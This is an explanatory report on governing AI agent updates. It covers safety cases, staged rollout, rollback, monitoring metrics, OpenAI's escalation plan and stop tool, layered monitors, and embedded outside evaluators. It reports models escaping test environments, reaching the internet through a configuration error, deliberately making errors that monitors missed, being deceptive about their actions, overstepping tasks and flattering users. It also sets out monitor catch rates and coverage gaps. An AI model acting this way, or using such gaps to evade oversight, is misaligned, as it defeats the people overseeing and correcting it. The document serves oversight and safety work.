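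OpenAI's guidelines describe what such documentation should cover. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own test environments, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passes them could still reach customers with a monitor suited to its predecessor.

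A safety case becomes outdated unless its writers also list the evidence that would void it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. The second and third columns below add examples of what could void each claim.

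| Claim | Evidence that would void it | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which the model scored well by getting round a control | Researchers who check the training data |
| Strong tests find no tendency to subvert | A harder test, or a newer checkpoint, that reveals one | Evaluators |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One confirmed attempt | Automated monitors or employees |
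| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Known cases that the monitor misses | Whoever retests the monitor |

The third claim depends on the fourth. In one test, a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the model's deliberate errors. If the model makes ten attempts, a monitor that catches 11% of attempts has a 31% chance of missing them all. A board would therefore need to know the catch rate to interpret a report of "no attempts observed".

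OpenAI has since begun requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A company could go further and have the approval lapse automatically when something voids the safety case, such as a new checkpoint or a failed test of the monitor. Otherwise, the people who want to continue the work must also decide when the safety case no longer holds.

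### Fixed versions, staged release and rollback

Staying on a dated version mainly helps operators, because what they have learned about the agent remains useful for longer. But a dated version keeps its old faults, including any security weakness the developer has since repaired in a newer one. A customer who skips three updates and then has to move also faces all the differences at once. Staying on a dated version keeps only the weights the same, so the answers can still change. Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 because of the machines and software that ran the models.

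An operator can roll back to the previous version only while that version still works. The engineer switched on the evening before gpt-5.2-codex shut down, so she had only a few hours in which she could go back. OpenAI had announced the shutdown three months earlier, and if she had switched at the start of May, she would have had almost twelve weeks with both models available. To roll back, she would also need to restore the old agent's prompt, permissions and alert threshold, because a monitor adjusted to the new agent may no longer suit the old one. Rollback can't undo what the new agent has already done, such as deleting a customer's records.

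In a staged release, only a small part of the work goes to the new version at first. In the earlier example, an AI system handled 10,000 tasks a day, and an update raised its failure rate from 1% to 4%. Auditors who heard about the update that day checked 10% of all tasks, or 1,000 a day, instead of their usual 100. They finished 300 audits in about seven hours, during which the update caused 90 extra failures. If the company sends the new version only 5% of the tasks, or 500 a day, and the auditors check every one, the same 300 audits take twice as long, about 14 hours, but the update causes only 9 extra failures in that time.

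A small trial can miss rare faults. If the new version destroys data once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 97% chance that 300 audits will include no such case. It can also miss faults that appear only at scale. A dozen agents in a pilot might never have built the message board through which some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared what they found. And a trial helps only if it measures the right thing. Users liked the flattering GPT-4o, for example, so their approval did not reveal the problem.

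### Fresh records and operating metrics

After an update, operators need a record of how reliable the new version is. They could discard the old record, but this wastes information if the versions are similar. An intermediate option is to count each old result as a fraction *w* of a new one. If *k*₀ of *n*₀ old audits and *k* of *n* new ones found failures, then

estimated failure rate = (*wk*₀ + *k*) / (*wn*₀ + *n*).

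The auditors had found 20 failures in 2,000 audits. With *w* = 1, they needed 1,000 audits of the new version, or ten days at their usual 100 a day, before their estimate reached 2%. With *w* = 0.05, the old record counts as one failure in 100 audits, and the estimate should reach 2% after 50 new audits, or half a day. The lower *w* also makes the estimate less stable when an update has changed nothing. The coding company's reviewer would need such a record for each type of task. It should include a random sample of the tests she now skims, or it will cover only the work she already distrusts.

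Governance bodies need a different record, of whether the safeguards still work as intended. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers regularly report operating metrics:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover;
- how long it takes from an alert to an intervention;
- how many changes the agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle, and how good a sample of the reviews is;
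- how many exceptions to the permission and isolation rules are in force, and how old they are.

These figures could reveal drift that no single decision would. If the reviewer has six hours a day and the agent submits 60 changes, she has six minutes for each. If the agent submits 150 a day by the autumn, she has under two and a half minutes. The company's policy still requires the same review, but the committee can see from the two numbers that she has less than half as much time to do it.

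Some of these details would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest two tiers. The public would get summarised or redacted figures in safety reports, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the complete data in confidence. For example, the public might learn that monitors cover 97% of agent sessions, but only the auditor would learn which sessions they miss. Nobody has tested whether this catches drift in time. A company that has to report how fast it responds to alerts might also start closing them too quickly, which is a reason to sample the quality of its decisions as well.

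An outside audit can check such figures against how a company actually works. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they use and monitor AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically rather than wait for releases, so it can notice when procedures change without a new model. The developers approved which private information METR could publish, so the public version is less complete than the reports the developers received.

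### OpenAI's escalation plan

A record helps only if someone acts on it. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

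The August plan reverses the default of 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Under the plan, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult because the activity was real. The new default makes sense if incidents cost much more than pauses. If a pause costs *C*, an incident costs *H*, and a pause reliably prevents the incident, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above *C*/*H*. If a pause costs $50,000 and an incident costs $5 million, that threshold is 1%.

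By early December, OpenAI had put much of the machinery in place, but the rules for using it were harder to confirm.

| Element | Plan in August 2026 | State by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice within 30 minutes, as a goal | Achieved in one real case in September |
| Pause | Expected after 30 more minutes unless staff can show a false alarm | No public confirmation that the rule is in force |
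| Means of stopping | Tools in development | A job stops within 35 seconds of the order |
| Nobody responds | Automatic termination in development | Monitors can themselves order a stop |
| Decision rights | To be clarified | Holders not publicly named |

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using job for models at least as capable as Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). When it replayed the July attack, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the real break-in. OpenAI ran this replay itself, on an incident it had already studied. The September case is better evidence because the monitors were running live when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. They flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review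 it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

OpenAI stops research jobs through Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Once someone withdraws permission, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor accompanying each frontier training run can also order a stop.

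People and inspection schedules therefore now cause most of the delay. In late October, OpenAI's monitors checked frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work, and the company was moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the check, the notice and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent running twenty commands a minute could run 1,800 in the hour and a half before anyone pauses it. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of failure, in which a controller makes the right decision but the organisation's procedure delays it until it is too late to help.

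OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. If no one is named to make these decisions, an engineer on call at night may hesitate to stop an expensive run, even with a tool that can do it in 35 seconds.

### Tired reviewers

Frequent alerts wear people out, and staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next real one. OpenAI tries to avoid this by passing activity through several automated stages before it reaches a person. The first stage uses activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, set to catch as much as possible. A reviewing model then reads the recent reasoning and actions. If something still looks suspicious, an investigating agent with access to the full record examines it.

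Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them contain a real problem. Each stage catches 95% of the real problems it receives. The probes also flag 5% of harmless sessions, and each of the next two stages wrongly passes on 2% of the harmless sessions it receives. With the probes alone, people would receive about 5,000 alerts a day. With all three stages, they would receive about 11, of which 8 or 9 would be real. But the system would catch 86% of the problems instead of 95%, because each stage misses some.

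An update can weaken the probes without anyone noticing, so OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag. In the example, the probes miss one problem every two days, and the sample would catch one of these about every six weeks. If a new model doubled the number of missed problems, staff might not notice for months. If it cut the probes' catch rate to 50%, the sample would catch a missed problem every four or five days. The sample can therefore reveal a large drop in a monitor's performance, but it nearly doubles the work of the second stage. OpenAI does not use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning runs or internal coding sessions, which go straight to the reviewing model.

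Better filtering also costs money. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. That is a lot of money for a large training run, but a company can plan for it, unlike the cost of a break-in.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so testing final checkpoints could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model alone. Embedded evaluators should therefore help everyone who relies on outside reports learn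 of changes sooner.

By December, OpenAI had a programme, but with less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. It announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their controls during training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the terms.
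- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

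ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gives these groups checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. This is far more than outside evaluators usually get. The restrictions mostly concern access to people. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. None of the groups gets access to the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

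This gap is important for the kind of lag in the Hugging Face case. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and an evaluator might have learned of it from a chat or message thread long before it appeared in any document. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

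Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Those can be good reasons, but an outsider can't tell when they are. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to see what the evidence doesn't cover.

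By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire, its AI safety partner. It had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but the two sides failed to agree, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which cites The Information.

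Whether the evaluators reduce lag will depend on how their findings are used. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes building each assessment around a specific safety claim by the developer, which the evaluators then try to verify or refute. The developer would find it hard to dismiss a refutation of its own claim as irrelevant.

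### When every layer has the same source

More reports do not help much if they all rest on the same information. Suppose 10% of new versions are unsafe, and a careful report is favourable for 95% of safe versions and 20% of unsafe ones. After one favourable report, the chance that the version is unsafe falls from 10% to about 2.3%. After three favourable reports that rest on separate evidence, it falls to about 0.1%. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, the chance is still 2.3%, and a committee that counts all three as separate evidence will underestimate it by a factor of about 22.

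The coding company could easily make this mistake, because its reviewer reads the agent's own explanation along with the code. If the committee then relies on the reviewer's summary and the monitor also reads the agent's explanation, all three layers judge the agent largely by its own account. Management of change can make this worse, because when everyone on the engineer's list updates their beliefs from her message, they will agree with each other and share any mistake in it.

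Embedded evaluators are meant to add a separate source of information, but OpenAI still supplies their data and selects many of their contacts. The analysis can also depend on OpenAI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their reading to AI agents and accepted free use of OpenAI's models, so a blind spot in those models could have affected both the behaviour they were investigating and their analysis of it.

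A low-effort precaution is to give each layer some evidence that no other layer has filtered. Each month, the committee could pick twenty of the agent's changes at random and ask an engineer from another team to check them without seeing the agent's explanations. Twenty changes are too few to estimate an error rate well. But if the reviewer reports that the agent makes almost no mistakes and the engineer finds four in the sample, the committee has good reason to doubt the reviewer's summary.

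### Learning from limited use or holding a model back

All this checking slows releases, as OpenAI acknowledges. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the escape through the configuration error. Faster checks are possible, but they find fewer problems. In April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI was planning automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, amid reports that it had shortened its safety reviews. Later that month, the flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's automated tests.

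The main argument for releasing a model early to a limited group is that some failures appear only in real use. For example, limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method for finding such failures, in which a reasoning model reads real conversations for signs that the assistant has failed a user, including signs the user has not noticed.

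Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, accepts this argument only if developers use the failures to find the underlying problem. If they patch each symptom as it appears, visible failures will become rarer while the cause remains, and those in the layers above will conclude that the model has improved. Limited use also teaches little if the failure can't be undone or nobody notices it.

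The case for holding a model back starts from those exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with High capability need safeguards before deployment, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. The Hugging Face attack supports requiring safeguards during development, because the damage occurred in testing, before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its task without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests revealed these faults before any public use, which weakens the claim that only real use reveals serious faults.

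Developers that hold back risk losing their position to competitors. Partly to prevent this, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This is close to the rule of Carlucci and colleagues, but applied to a whole industry before training instead of to one company after deployment. It would need a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also come from its own internal code, so nobody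 outside can verify them.

The two approaches overlap, because narrow use under safeguards that cover it is a form of limited deployment. They disagree about what a developer must show first. For the coding company's agent, a working rollback, a database backup and a monitor tested on the new version are probably enough to begin a small trial, since the likely failures are visible and repairable. If a model might break out of its test environment, then before trying to learn from its mistakes, the developer should test the containment and name the person who can stop the run.
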